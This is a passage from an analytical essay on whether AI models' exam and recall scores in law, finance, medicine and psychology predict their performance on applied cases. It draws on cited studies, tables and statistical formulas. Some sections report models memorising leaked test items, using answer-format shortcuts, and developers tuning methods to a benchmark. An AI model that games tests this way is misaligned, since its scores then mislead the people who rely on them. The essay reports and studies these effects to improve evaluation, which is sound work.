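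The two benchmarks also rank models differently on applying the law. Their application scores correlate at only 0.01, or 0.23 without the Qwen3.5 models, so no recall score could predict both well.

PoliLegal gives some reason to prefer LexEval, but the correlation of 0.95 is based on only eight models, and its 95% interval runs from 0.73 to 0.99. Both tests are also mainly multiple choice, which can raise the correlation. PoliLegal's questions probably depend more on careful reading than on legal judgment, so a model that sorts hotline calls correctly might still give a caller bad advice.

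Huang and colleagues also trained a model of their own, starting from Qwen3-30B, and tested it with different combinations of training.

| Training | LexEval memorising | LexEval inference | PoliLegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7 | 63.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning on tasks | 51.0 | 71.7 | 84.5 |
| Further general and legal text, then fine-tuning | 54.8 | 75.4 | 86.9 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 60.4 | 76.4 | 87.4 |

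Fine-tuning alone raised the inference score by 8 points and the PoliLegal score by 6, while the memorising score fell by less than a point. Reinforcement learning raised the memorising score by almost 6 points but the other two by only 1 point each.

The fine-tuning data included examples of predicting charges, applicable laws and sentences, which are also LexEval inference tasks, so some of the 8 points may reflect practice at those tasks rather than better legal reasoning. The results are still evidence against the claim about shared gains, because the two scores rose at different stages of training.

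### Three levels of finance exam

The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification for investment professionals has three exams that move from fundamentals towards cases. *THaLLE* (2024) describes Level I as 180 multiple-choice questions on basic concepts and tools, with an average human pass rate of 41% over ten years. Level I also covers quantitative methods, so it tests more than recall. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025), most questions at Levels II and III come with multiple tables and a case description several paragraphs long. Level II is multiple choice, and Level III adds short essays.

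Early studies found that language models did poorly on the CFA exams. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 980 mock exam questions, and six models passed all three levels.

| Exam | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Level I | 97.6% | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
| Level II | 94.3% | GPT-5 |
| Level III, multiple choice | 86.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Level III, written answers | 92.0% | Gemini 3.0 Pro |

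The paper's abstract labels the 97.6% as a Level II score, but it also lists GPT-5's 94.3% as the best Level II score, so the 97.6% is presumably a Level I score.

The best multiple-choice score fell by 11 points between Level I and Level III, so a Level I score would overestimate performance on the later cases. But the six models that passed Level I also passed Levels II and III, which gives some support to the claim about adequacy, at least if the criterion is another exam. The best written score at Level III was higher than the best multiple-choice score, so models did not always do worse when they had to write an answer.

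The top-scoring model differed from one exam to the next, but this is weak evidence that the levels test different abilities. A Level II mock exam has 88 questions, so two would have 176. At a score of 94%, the standard error would be nearly 2 points, enough to change the order of models with similar scores.

Format seems to matter more within CFA Level III. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) tested 23 models on mock exams and found that the leading models scored similarly on multiple choice but varied considerably on the essays, so the multiple-choice scores would have been little help in choosing among them for written analysis. Both parts concern cases, so a difference between recall and case analysis can't easily explain the wider spread on the essays.

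Whether a model passes also depends on the threshold researchers set. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* required an average of 65% across the two parts, so a model that scored 85% on multiple choice and 45% on essays would pass. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* required 60% overall and at least 50% in every topic.

### Freelance projects

Exams don't require work that a client would pay for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests whether AI agents can produce such work. It gives them real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

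Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* gives much higher scores for newer models. It also lists their results on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work scored both with a rubric and with an Elo rating based on head-to-head comparisons.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Remote Labor Index | AA-Briefcase, rubric | AA-Briefcase, Elo |
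|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% | 66.1% | 1785 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 21.3% | 61.2% | 1800 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 17.9% | 61.5% | 1669 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 20.8% | 52.0% | 1569 |

Fable 5.2 scored highest on both the exam and the freelance projects, but the exam was a poor guide to the size of its lead. It led Opus 5.5 by 6.5 points on the exam and 20 points on the projects, where it succeeded almost twice as often. GPT-6 Astra scored 8 points below Fable 5.1 on the exam but 3 points above it on the projects. Across the four models, the correlation between exam and project scores is 0.74, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be positive or negative.

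The exam's questions often require reasoning, and the models could use tools, so it isn't a recall test. A weak link between exam scores and freelance performance would therefore not show that factual knowledge is a poor predictor of it.

The AA-Briefcase columns show how much the choice of scoring method can matter. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 are almost equal on the rubric but 131 points apart on Elo. Under the standard Elo formula, the higher-rated model's expected share of wins is

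1 / (1 + 10<sup>−131/400</sup>) ≈ 0.68

Opus 5.5 would therefore win about two-thirds of comparisons against a model with the same rubric score. The two methods also rank different models first, Fable 5.2 on the rubric and Opus 5.5 on Elo.

### Research work marked against an employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). The two models in the title are roughly level on Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. But when Epoch AI graded their work by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

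An employer who relied on the index would have treated the two models as interchangeable. But two models are too few to measure how well the index predicts work in general. If their scores differ on both measures, the correlation is always exactly 1 or −1, and if they tie on either measure, it is undefined.

Gaps between tied models are also expected even when a proxy works fairly well. Zhu's predictions of work benchmarks had a typical error of about half a standard deviation. If the errors for two models are independent, models with the same predicted score will typically differ by 0.5 × √2, or about 0.7 standard deviations. Whether a gap of 17 points is larger than that depends on how widely models' scores on Epoch AI's tasks vary.

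None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A multiple-choice exam would reveal little of this, because candidates don't have to decide which findings matter.

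## Why a link found in people need not hold in models

Licensing boards accept exam results partly because people with higher scores tend to do slightly better in practice, though most of the evidence comes from medicine. This link depends on how people learn, so it may not carry over to models.

### What exam scores predict about doctors

*Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed 3,424 doctors in Ontario and Quebec who had taken two licensing exams. The written exam had about 450 multiple-choice questions and 36 to 40 clinical problems about decisions where a mistake could affect the patient. The clinical skills exam had 20 staged cases, which put it at the "shows how" level of Miller's pyramid.

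The table shows how multiple-choice scores correlated with scores on the clinical skills exam. The last column corrects for chance error, using the reliabilities Tamblyn and colleagues reported.

| Clinical skills exam | Correlation with multiple choice | Corrected for chance error |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Problem-solving | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Gathering information | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Communication | 0.10 | 0.16 |

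A doctor's multiple-choice score was thus a moderate guide to solving problems in a staged case and a poor guide to talking with patients.

Tamblyn and colleagues then counted the complaints that regulators upheld against these doctors during their first 2 to 12 years of practice. They adjusted for sex, specialty, province and country of training. The next table shows how much the complaint rate changed when a score was two standard deviations lower.

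| Score | Change in complaint rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Written exam, multiple choice | +25% | +3% to +50% |
| Written exam, clinical decisions | +51% | +25% to +84% |
| Skills exam, communication | +38% | +18% to +62% |
| Skills exam, gathering information | −2% | −17% to +16% |
| Skills exam, problem-solving | +2% | −12% to +19% |

Written case decisions were more strongly linked to complaints than multiple-choice answers were, even though the case score was much less reliable (0.64 against 0.91). The intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Two parts of the staged exam had no link with complaints, so a more lifelike test isn't automatically a better predictor. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that the written cases predicted complaints well because their designers had chosen decisions that doctors often get wrong.

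Studies of patient deaths find small effects too. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) analysed 150,907 patients of 1,744 doctors in Pennsylvania hospitals, all with one of five serious conditions, such as a heart attack or pneumonia. After adjustment for differences between patients, doctors and hospitals, each standard deviation increase in a doctor's US licensing exam score was associated with 6% lower odds of death in hospital (interval 1% to 11%). Since 2.7% of the patients died, that is roughly 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

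Differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the likelihood of death, which leaves little for any exam to predict. The exam explains only a small part of that 5%, since Abulela and colleagues' estimates imply a correlation of about 0.14 in magnitude between a doctor's score and that doctor's effect on the odds of death. The study also came from researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which maintains the exam's data and has an interest in showing that the exam works.

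ABIM, the board that certifies US specialists in internal medicine, reports a similar pattern for its continuing test of knowledge. Among more than 4,000 hospital doctors, the top quarter of scorers had a seven-day patient death rate 8% lower than the bottom quarter. The patients had come to hospital in the two years before the doctors took the test, so the scores didn't strictly predict the deaths. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links poor results in postgraduate medical exams to later disciplinary sanctions.

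*Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* cites a systematic review that found minimal correlation between scores on two stages of the US exam and other measures of trainees, including supervisors' ratings. Either the exam doesn't measure something that supervisors notice, or the ratings are unreliable, or both.

### From one case to the next

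Doing well on one case only weakly predicts how well a person will do on the next. In the 1960s, medical educators began testing clinical reasoning with patient problems on paper, in which the candidate chose each step. A candidate's scores on different problems correlated at only about 0.1 to 0.2, although the educators had expected to measure a general skill (van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2019, *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning*). Educators call this content specificity. The review *Clinical Reasoning* reports that people perform inconsistently even on two problems with the same diagnosis.

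Exams get round this by using many cases. If scores on any two cases correlate at *r*, the reliability of a test with *k* cases is

reliability = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

With *r* = 0.15, reliability is 0.15 for one case, 0.41 for four cases and 0.78 for 20. The Canadian results are close to these values. The clinical skills exam had 20 cases and an overall reliability of 0.77, while its communication score came from three or four cases and had a reliability of 0.41.

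Norman, Bordage and colleagues found that about 80% of the chance error in case scores came from differences between questions within the same case rather than differences between cases. For example, a candidate might choose the right test for a patient and then the wrong drug. This suggests that much of what people need for a case is specific knowledge. It is also a reason not to judge a person or a model by one impressive diagnosis.

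### The dispute over the psychology licensing exam

Psychology has much less evidence of this kind. The Examination for Professional Practice in Psychology (EPPP), whose practice questions were included in MMLU, was for decades a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards (ASPPB), which owns the exam, then developed a second part to test skills. In October 2022, the ASPPB decided that the exam would consist of both parts from January 2026.

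If knowledge scores predicted skill well enough, a second part of the exam to test skills would add little. Callahan, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *The Enhanced Examination for Professional Practice in Psychology*, accepted that testing skills might be worthwhile but objected that nobody had shown what the new part measured. ASPPB had surveyed psychologists about their work and written questions to match. It had not reported whether the questions measured the six separate competencies they were meant to cover or one general ability, and it did not plan to study whether the scores were suitable for deciding who may practise.

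Callahan and colleagues also worried about who would fail. Among 4,892 people who took the knowledge exam in one large state, the first-attempt failure rate was 38.5% for Black candidates, 35.6% for Hispanic candidates, 24% for Asian candidates and 14.1% for white candidates. These figures don't by themselves show that the questions are biased, but they make it more harmful to use an exam whose link to good practice is unproven. CLEAR's *New skills component for psychology licensing exam* also mentions doubt about whether a multiple-choice exam can assess clinical skills at all.

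Cost was also an issue. The Texas Tribune reported that the skills part would have added $450 to an $800 exam, and that the Texas licensing authority led the opposition by considering a cheaper exam of its own. ASPPB gave way and paused the requirement in *A New Path Forward*, but maintained that a licensing exam should cover practical skills as well as knowledge.

The compromise is a single exam that will start in the last quarter of 2027 and become the only version on 1 April 2028, according to ASPPB's *Updates on the EPPP's Accessibility, Eligibility, and Cost for 2028*. It will include sets of questions about a scenario, along with audio and video. Candidates will pass or fail on their total score, so strong knowledge may make up for weak skills.

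The dispute produced little evidence on whether either part predicts good practice. Psychotherapy Notes' *ASPPB gives up on requiring Psychology licensing boards to use the EPPP*, a critical commentary, claims that no clinical exam for a mental health licence has ever correlated with later safety or effectiveness. Ortiz (2023) came closer to testing the link in a dissertation on 190 people. EPPP scores rose with scores on the GRE, a general entrance exam for graduate study, and with the wealth and status of a candidate's family. EPPP scores had no significant link with hours of supervised assessment and therapy before the doctorate, and weak positive links with a few self-reported competencies, such as seeking supervision.

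### The assumption behind a human exam

Medical exams probably predict how well doctors practice partly because knowledge and skill have a common source. A student who works hard for years reads more textbooks and also sees more patients. The exam measures what the student learned from reading, and an employer can use the score to infer something about the skill gained from seeing patients.

A common cause can produce this link even if knowing a fact never helps with a case, just as overall ability can among models. For example, if knowledge and case skill each correlate at 0.7 with the amount of training a person has had, and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.49. But if some candidates can acquire the knowledge without the training, a high score is no longer a sign of practice for them, and the correlation can disappear.

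Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context Matching is not Reasoning* that the hard part for people is retaining knowledge, and that examiners trust someone who has it to apply it. Language models, they say, retain vast amounts of text but apply it less consistently. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly told VentureBeat that people presumably solve exam problems in a more general way, so assumptions that hold for them may not hold for models.

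Exams also leave out what every human candidate already knows. Ernest Davis of New York University gave VentureBeat the example of a zoology exam, which won't ask whether each animal is born, lives for a while and dies, although someone running a laboratory or a farmyard needs to understand this.

The contrast between people and models is easy to overstate, because models also get something like practice from the case reports and worked exam cases in their training text, which includes textbooks too. Factors such as model size can also affect both factual and case performance, producing a strong correlation across models. That correlation is less dependable when a developer changes only one part of training. In the training experiments for Psyche-R1, for example, textbook-style questions raised the theory score and lowered the case score.

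Ortiz's result also complicates the evidence from people. If years of supervised practice had no detectable effect on psychologists' exam scores, the common source may be weaker in psychology than in medicine. Students who enter doctoral programmes may already have such similar training that differences in hours of practice hardly matter.

### Questions that are hard for people and for models

If a model is just a very strong candidate, the questions that are hard for people should also be hard for the model. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) tested this with Spain's January 2026 exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They ran GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models, each with a neutral prompt and with one that asked the model to answer as an expert. Each of these 12 configurations answered the same 839 questions once.

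The best configuration got 94.8% right. For 828 of the questions, the researchers also compared the share of human candidates who answered correctly with the share of configurations that did. The two shares had a Spearman correlation of 0.40, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.45.

The correlation between how hard questions were for people and for models was 0.40. It could not have been close to 1, because all 12 configurations got the same 668 of the 828 questions right, so four-fifths of the questions tied as the easiest for models. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón therefore simulated candidates who found the same questions harder or easier as people did, but were uniformly better. The simulated correlation was 0.63, with a range of 0.59 to 0.66. The observed correlation is clearly lower, which suggests that models find partly different questions hard.

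An examiner can usually assume that a person who scores 95% knows the basics and missed some of the hardest questions. A model with the same score may have missed questions that most candidates would get right, so its score doesn't show whether it knows the easy facts that a case may require.

This evidence is limited because the 12 configurations come from only four models and two companies, and the comparison depends on how the researchers set up the simulation. When models answered incorrectly, they picked the wrong option most popular with people about as often as the researchers expected from how plausible each option was, so there was no sign of a distinctly non-human pattern in the mistakes themselves. The published results don't separate recall questions from case questions, so it is unclear from them which kind causes the mismatch.

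### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination is the simplest way for a model to get a fact right and a case wrong. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the test and can answer a share *p* of the rest, its score is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*

A model that could answer 70% of an exam's questions without having seen them will score 76% if it has memorised a fifth of them. Memorising those questions won't help it with a new patient's case. If a recall test has leaked into some models' training data more than others', the leak will also weaken the correlation between that test and a case test that none of them has seen. If both tests have leaked into the same models' training data, the correlation will be stronger instead.

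VentureBeat describes a well-known early experiment in which GPT-4 did very well on programming contest problems from before 2021, when developers gathered its training data, but much worse on later ones. Given only a problem's title, it could sometimes produce a link to the contest where the problem had appeared. The later problems might also have been harder, but the contest links are difficult to explain without memorisation.

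Thapa and colleagues found test questions in the training data for two medical models. The data for MedReason, a medical reasoning model, contained questions from MedXpertQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and the data for m1 contained questions from PubMedQA. The researchers removed the known overlaps and retrained the models before testing them.

Wen and colleagues looked for memorisation by changing the order of the answer options. They tested eight models on four medical benchmarks, using samples of 100 questions that the models had answered correctly. A model that understood the question should choose the same answer when that answer moves from B to D. In a harder version, they added wrong options from other questions until each question had 26 options.

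Most large models kept their answers, although those without built-in reasoning became somewhat less consistent with 26 options. The small models changed theirs much more often, even with the original options. Wen and colleagues conclude that the small models had memorised answers and repeated them without adapting to the new order. A model that favours certain letters could produce a similar result without having memorised any questions. In either case, the original score overestimated what the model could work out.

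The small models did better when Wen and colleagues turned the same questions into true-or-false statements. This suggests the models often had the knowledge but used a shortcut when the familiar format allowed it. However, the paper's figures may not all be reliable, because its table lists the same number of correct answers for o1-mini and a much larger Llama model on three of the four benchmarks, which looks like a copying error.

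Memorising the exact questions can't explain the models' high scores in Spain, because the exams took place in January 2026, after the models' release. The training data probably included similar questions from earlier years, but human candidates practise on those too.

### Clues in the answer options

In a multiple-choice question, the candidate knows that one of a few listed answers is correct. This helps models, since GPT-4o scored lower on neurosurgery vignettes without the options.

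Wen and colleagues replaced the right answer with "none of the above". A model that can identify the right answer should also detect that it is missing, but all eight models often chose a wrong option, especially those without built-in reasoning. Another version left out "none of the above" and instructed the models to say so if no answer was correct. Most models then gave the right response less than 40% of the time.

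The models had answered these questions correctly in their original form. If a model scores 90% on an exam but gets only 40% of those correctly answered questions right after the change, its score falls to 36%. The real figure could be lower, because the samples came from questions that several models had got right and were probably easier than average. Zhou and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-4o with their rewritten exam questions.

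The same failure could occur in clinical practice, where a patient may have a disease that is not on the doctor's list of suspects, and a model that always picks from the list will get the case wrong. But part of the failure could be a habit learned from exams, since "none of the above" is rarely correct on the tests in models' training data. Wen and colleagues admit that exam habits would also mislead people on some versions of the test. They expected people to do well on the versions they used, but they didn't test any human participants.

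Models might also exploit clues in the wording, for instance by picking the longest option. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón measured how well such clues work alone on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. Always choosing the longest option gave 34.6%, and a program that used several surface features gave 34.4%. Such clues help, but they are far too weak to produce a score of 95%. The data also did not show that the models were more likely to be right on questions where the clues pointed to the correct answer.

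### Wording and details that should not matter

A real patient's story contains details unrelated to the problem, and two patients will describe the same problem in different words. An exam question has one fixed wording, so it can't show whether a model would give the same answer if the question were worded differently.

In the true-or-false experiment, which removed the other answer options, o1 and QwQ-32B became much less consistent at recognising a correct answer as true but stayed fairly consistent at rejecting a wrong one. Two 70-billion-parameter Llama models showed nearly the opposite pattern. This seems to reflect a tendency in some models to answer "false" and in others to answer "true", more than a difference in medical knowledge. A doctor who asks a model to confirm a diagnosis would get different advice depending on that tendency.

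Mitchell also found that ChatGPT's performance on questions from a business school exam could vary substantially when she rephrased them slightly. Irrelevant facts about a patient can have a similar effect. Changing only the patient's gender shifted models' accuracy on MENTAT's monitoring questions.

### Facts the model has to ask for

Models can lose points when they have to gather the facts themselves, as GPT-4o did in the neurosurgery interviews. The Spanish exams show this problem differently, because some questions refer to a picture that García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón supplied in some runs and withheld in others. The odds of a correct answer to these questions were 0.33 times the odds for other questions when the picture was supplied, and 0.11 times when it was withheld. A model that gets 95% of the other questions right would get about 86% of the picture questions right with the picture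 and 68% without it.

A score of 68% without the picture is still far above chance. Many of these questions must be answerable from the text and the options, so a good score on them doesn't prove that a model can read a scan. A model can also get through an exam without noticing, or at least without saying, that it lacks something it needs. The exam gives no credit for asking to see the scan, so a model that refused to answer without it would lose marks.

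### Starting from a wrong answer

Doctors often revise their early impression of a case. Thapa and colleagues tested whether models could do the same. They began each model's response with a sentence such as "Hmm, I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option, then an admission of doubt and a promise to think more, and had the model continue. They used three versions of the sentence and averaged the results over their 11 medical benchmarks.

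| Model | Ordinary score | After a wrong start | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.4% | 29.3% | 15.1 |
| MedReason | 50.4% | 24.4% | 26.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, imitation training only | 51.9% | 32.6% | 19.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, with reinforcement learning | 52.9% | 45.2% | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on m23k | 56.1% | 45.3% | 10.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 58.1% | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.2% | 58.7% | 9.5 |
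| GPT-4o | 68.2% | 63.7% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.7% | 68.0% | 3.7 |
| o4-mini | 74.4% | 74.3% | 0.1 |

The first five models all derive from the same small Llama model. The m23k data set consists of medical questions with long worked answers by DeepSeek-R1.

Ordinary scores predicted the ranking after a wrong start very well, with a correlation of 0.96 across the ten models. The exceptions come from training. MedReason, which is Llama with extra training on medical reasoning, scored 6 points higher than the original on ordinary questions but 5 points lower after a wrong start, and its developers would have seen only the improvement on a normal exam.

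Imitation training on hard reasoning questions raised the m23k model's ordinary reasoning score by 2 points, but its score on the same questions after a wrong start fell from 35.8% to 30.0%.

Thapa and colleagues also fixed most of the problem by training on m23k with about a quarter of the examples beginning with a wrong idea that the worked answer then corrected. The overall score after a wrong start rose from 45.3% to 53.8%, while the ordinary score rose only from 56.1% to 56.6%. The two versions would therefore look almost the same on a normal exam, even though one is much better at recovering from a mistake.

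A wrong start seems to disturb factual recall as much as case analysis. Thapa and colleagues report that most models lose a larger share of their score on reasoning questions, and call this a sign of brittle reasoning. But the reasoning scores were lower to begin with, and the ten models lose an average of about 10 percentage points on both kinds of question. This weakness may therefore not explain why a model would know a fact but get the case wrong.

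The result for o4-mini may also overstate how well it resists a wrong idea. OpenAI doesn't let outsiders write into the model's hidden reasoning, so the wrong idea was probably in the visible text, where it would be easier to ignore. Resisting it there is still useful, because a doctor who suggests a wrong diagnosis will also do so in visible text.

### Stronger models and imperfect doctors

Several of these weaknesses shrink as models improve. Shuffling the options mostly did not hurt larger models, and the wrong start barely affected o4-mini. Wen and colleagues found that models with better ordinary scores were generally more consistent in all three experiments. Those models, and most of the ones Thapa and colleagues tested, date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may do better still. If robustness rises with exam scores, the exam is a fair guide to robustness among models that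 differ widely in ability.

Two findings limit this reply. Every model did worse on the "none of the above" test, including o1, which scored 92% on MedQA. Models with equal scores can also differ in robustness. GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B tied at 68.2% on ordinary questions, but GPT-4o led by 5 points after a wrong start.

Another reply is that the link in people is itself weak. The corrected correlation between Canadian doctors' multiple-choice scores and their clinical skills was 0.43, whereas recall and case scores often correlate above 0.9 across models. Exam scores might therefore seem to predict applied skill better in models than in people.

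But the comparison understates the link in people. Every doctor in the Canadian study had gone through medical school, which had already removed most of the weak candidates, while many model studies include models that can barely take the test. The formula for range restriction also works in reverse. If the doctors' knowledge had been three times as spread out, and the rest of the relationship had stayed the same, their correlation of 0.43 would have been about 0.82.

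People also don't qualify by exam alone. ASPPB recommends that candidates finish their doctoral coursework, and all or most of their supervised experience, before they take the psychology exam. By then, supervisors have seen them work with clients and have had a chance to stop those who can't apply what they know. A model that answers the same questions may not have been screened on any work with clients.

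## What goes wrong when one score replaces the other, and how to test a proxy

An exam score can mislead in different ways, depending on whether people use it to choose between models, declare one fit for practice, track progress or steer training.

### Choosing between models

Suppose a buyer compares two random models and takes the one with the higher exam score. If exam and case scores follow normal distributions, the chance that this model is also ahead on cases is

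1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

where arcsin(*r*) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is *r*. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, derived the formula for pairs of people, but it applies equally to models.

The formula comes from subtracting one model's scores from the other's, which gives an exam difference and a case difference that also correlate at *r*. The model with the higher exam score also does better on cases whenever the two differences have the same sign. The points with matching signs fill two opposite wedges on a graph rescaled so that the cloud of possible differences is round. Each wedge has an angle of π/2 + arcsin(*r*), and dividing their total by the full circle, 2π, gives the formula.

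| Correlation | Chance that the better exam scorer is better on cases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 96% |

In the teaching note *CL*, Wuensch (2015) gives the example of fathers' and sons' heights, which correlated at 0.40 in data from 1896. At that correlation, the taller of two fathers would have the taller son only 63% of the time.

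These percentages are averages over all pairs, including very unequal ones. Buyers more often choose between models with similar scores, where the exam helps less. If one model leads by *d* standard deviations on the exam, its chance of leading on cases is

Φ(*rd* / √[2(1 − *r*²)])

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the value in brackets.

| Lead on the exam, in standard deviations | Chance at *r* = 0.7 | Chance at *r* = 0.9 |
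|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 56% |
| 1 | 76% | 93% |
| 2 | 92% | 99.8% |

However, choosing the wrong model may matter little when the candidates are similar. Among ten random models, the best at cases will on average score 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the buyer instead picks the top exam scorer and *r* is 0.7, that model's expected case score is 0.7 × 1.54, or 1.08 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 8 points, the average gap between the two models' case scores is 3.7 points. At *r* = 0.1 the gap is about 11 points, nearly as large as if the buyer had chosen at random.

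A medical benchmark shows that a recall score can be of little help when every model does well on it. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines and on two kinds of open-ended case.

| Task | Items | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a guideline recommendation | 319 | 97.5% and 99.7% |
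| Answer a stated question about a case | 852 | 29.2% and 65.8% |
| Find and address the problem in a real laboratory report | 365 | 18.2% and 44.7% |

The best and worst models were only seven questions apart on recall, so their ranking on recall is almost uninformative. The models also ranked differently on the two kinds of case, with a Spearman correlation of 0.19 (interval −0.51 to 0.73). Under the formula, the better of two models on one kind would also be better on the other about 56% of the time (from a third to three-quarters across the interval). OpenEvidence came seventh on the stated questions and first on the laboratory reports. A buyer therefore has to decide which kind of case matters before looking for a proxy.

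### Declaring a model fit for practice

A high correlation can't show where to set a pass mark. Suppose models average 80% on an exam and 55% on cases, with standard deviations of 8 and 10 points, and the two scores correlate at 0.9. The best straight-line prediction of a model's case score is

predicted *y* = *ȳ* + *r*(*s*<sub>y</sub>/*s*<sub>x</sub>)(*x* − *x̄*)

where *s*<sub>x</sub> and *s*<sub>y</sub> are the two standard deviations. The typical error is *s*<sub>y</sub>√(1 − *r*²), or 4.4 points. A model with 90% on the exam should therefore get about 66% on cases. If safe use requires 70%, it has roughly a one in five chance of being good enough. To have a 95% chance, it would need 99.7% on the exam.

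If every model scored 20 points higher on cases, *r* would be the same, but this model should get about 86% and would almost certainly meet the standard. Testing the proxy therefore requires setting a minimum acceptable case score and measuring how often models above a given exam score reach it.

A model with an acceptable average score can still make dangerous mistakes. *ELICITED* (2026) tested how models judge the urgency of emergency patients, on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Models ranked differently depending on the size of the errors counted, so the model that most often underestimated urgency didn't necessarily make the most large errors. A severe error meant giving a 4 or 5 to a patient recorded as a 1 or 2. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they made severe errors, but a model could also make one without reporting lower confidence.

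Ruling out rare errors also takes a very large test. If a model makes no severe errors in *n* independent cases, the upper 95% limit on its true rate of severe errors is about 3/*n*. For 100 cases, the number in NOHARM, that limit is about 3%. Showing that severe errors occur in fewer than one in 1,000 cases would take about 3,000 cases with no severe errors. A recall exam can't help because its wrong answers don't show how much harm a patient might suffer.

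Fitness also depends on who uses the model. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the Oxford trial in which members of the public consulted chatbots, to find where accuracy was lost.

| Test conditions | Correct condition identified |
|---|---|
| Model reads a doctor's full description | 95% |
| Model reads one message in the user's words | 83% |
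| Model talks with the user | 64% |
| User gives the final answer | 34% |

A better benchmark could reproduce the first two changes, which account for 31 of the 61 points lost. The other 30 depend on what people do with the advice, so researchers have to observe people using it. Raman and colleagues warn that the split may differ elsewhere.

Users' approval can't replace that observation. Raman and colleagues describe a study in which health workers preferred notes written with a model's help, but the model didn't improve their decisions about which patients to test for conditions such as malaria.

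### Tracking progress

Someone who follows exam scores from year to year can miss real progress in case analysis or see progress that isn't there. When recall scores are already close to the maximum, models can get much better at case analysis while those scores hardly change.

The opposite can happen when many developers compete on the same test. According to *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), developers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark, so their methods gradually come to suit its particular questions. This can happen even if nobody trains on those questions. Bean and colleagues also report that models which had been tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, and they attribute this to contamination.

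Picking the best of several versions can also make a model appear to have improved when it hasn't. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a model on an exam with a chance error of 2 points and releases the top scorer. Its score will be 3.7 points too high on average. Neither a new case test nor a new recall test would show a gain.

Readers often can't check for this. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Alaa and colleagues also object to long-running medical tests because drugs and patient populations change. A model could keep improving on an old answer key while its advice went out of date.

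### Steering training

Rewarding exam scores can weaken a correlation that was strong before. Suppose a model's exam score is the sum of its case ability and a separate skill that helps only with exams, such as spotting the expected answer. The correlation between exam score and case ability is then

*r* = *s*<sub>a</sub> / √(*s*<sub>a</sub>² + *s*<sub>e</sub>²)

where *s*<sub>a</sub> and *s*<sub>e</sub> are the standard deviations of case ability and exam skill across models. If these are 10 and 3 points, *r* is 0.96, and the better exam scorer is better at cases 91% of the time. Some developers then train hard for the exam and others don't, which raises *s*<sub>e</sub> to 10. The correlation falls to 0.71 and the chance to 75%, although no model has become worse at cases.

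If every developer gained the same amount of exam skill, the correlation would stay at 0.96. Exam scores would still give a good ranking, but they would overstate everyone's case ability by more than before. So a stable correlation doesn't show that training for the exam is harmless. Training can also lower case scores directly, as it may have done for MeChat.

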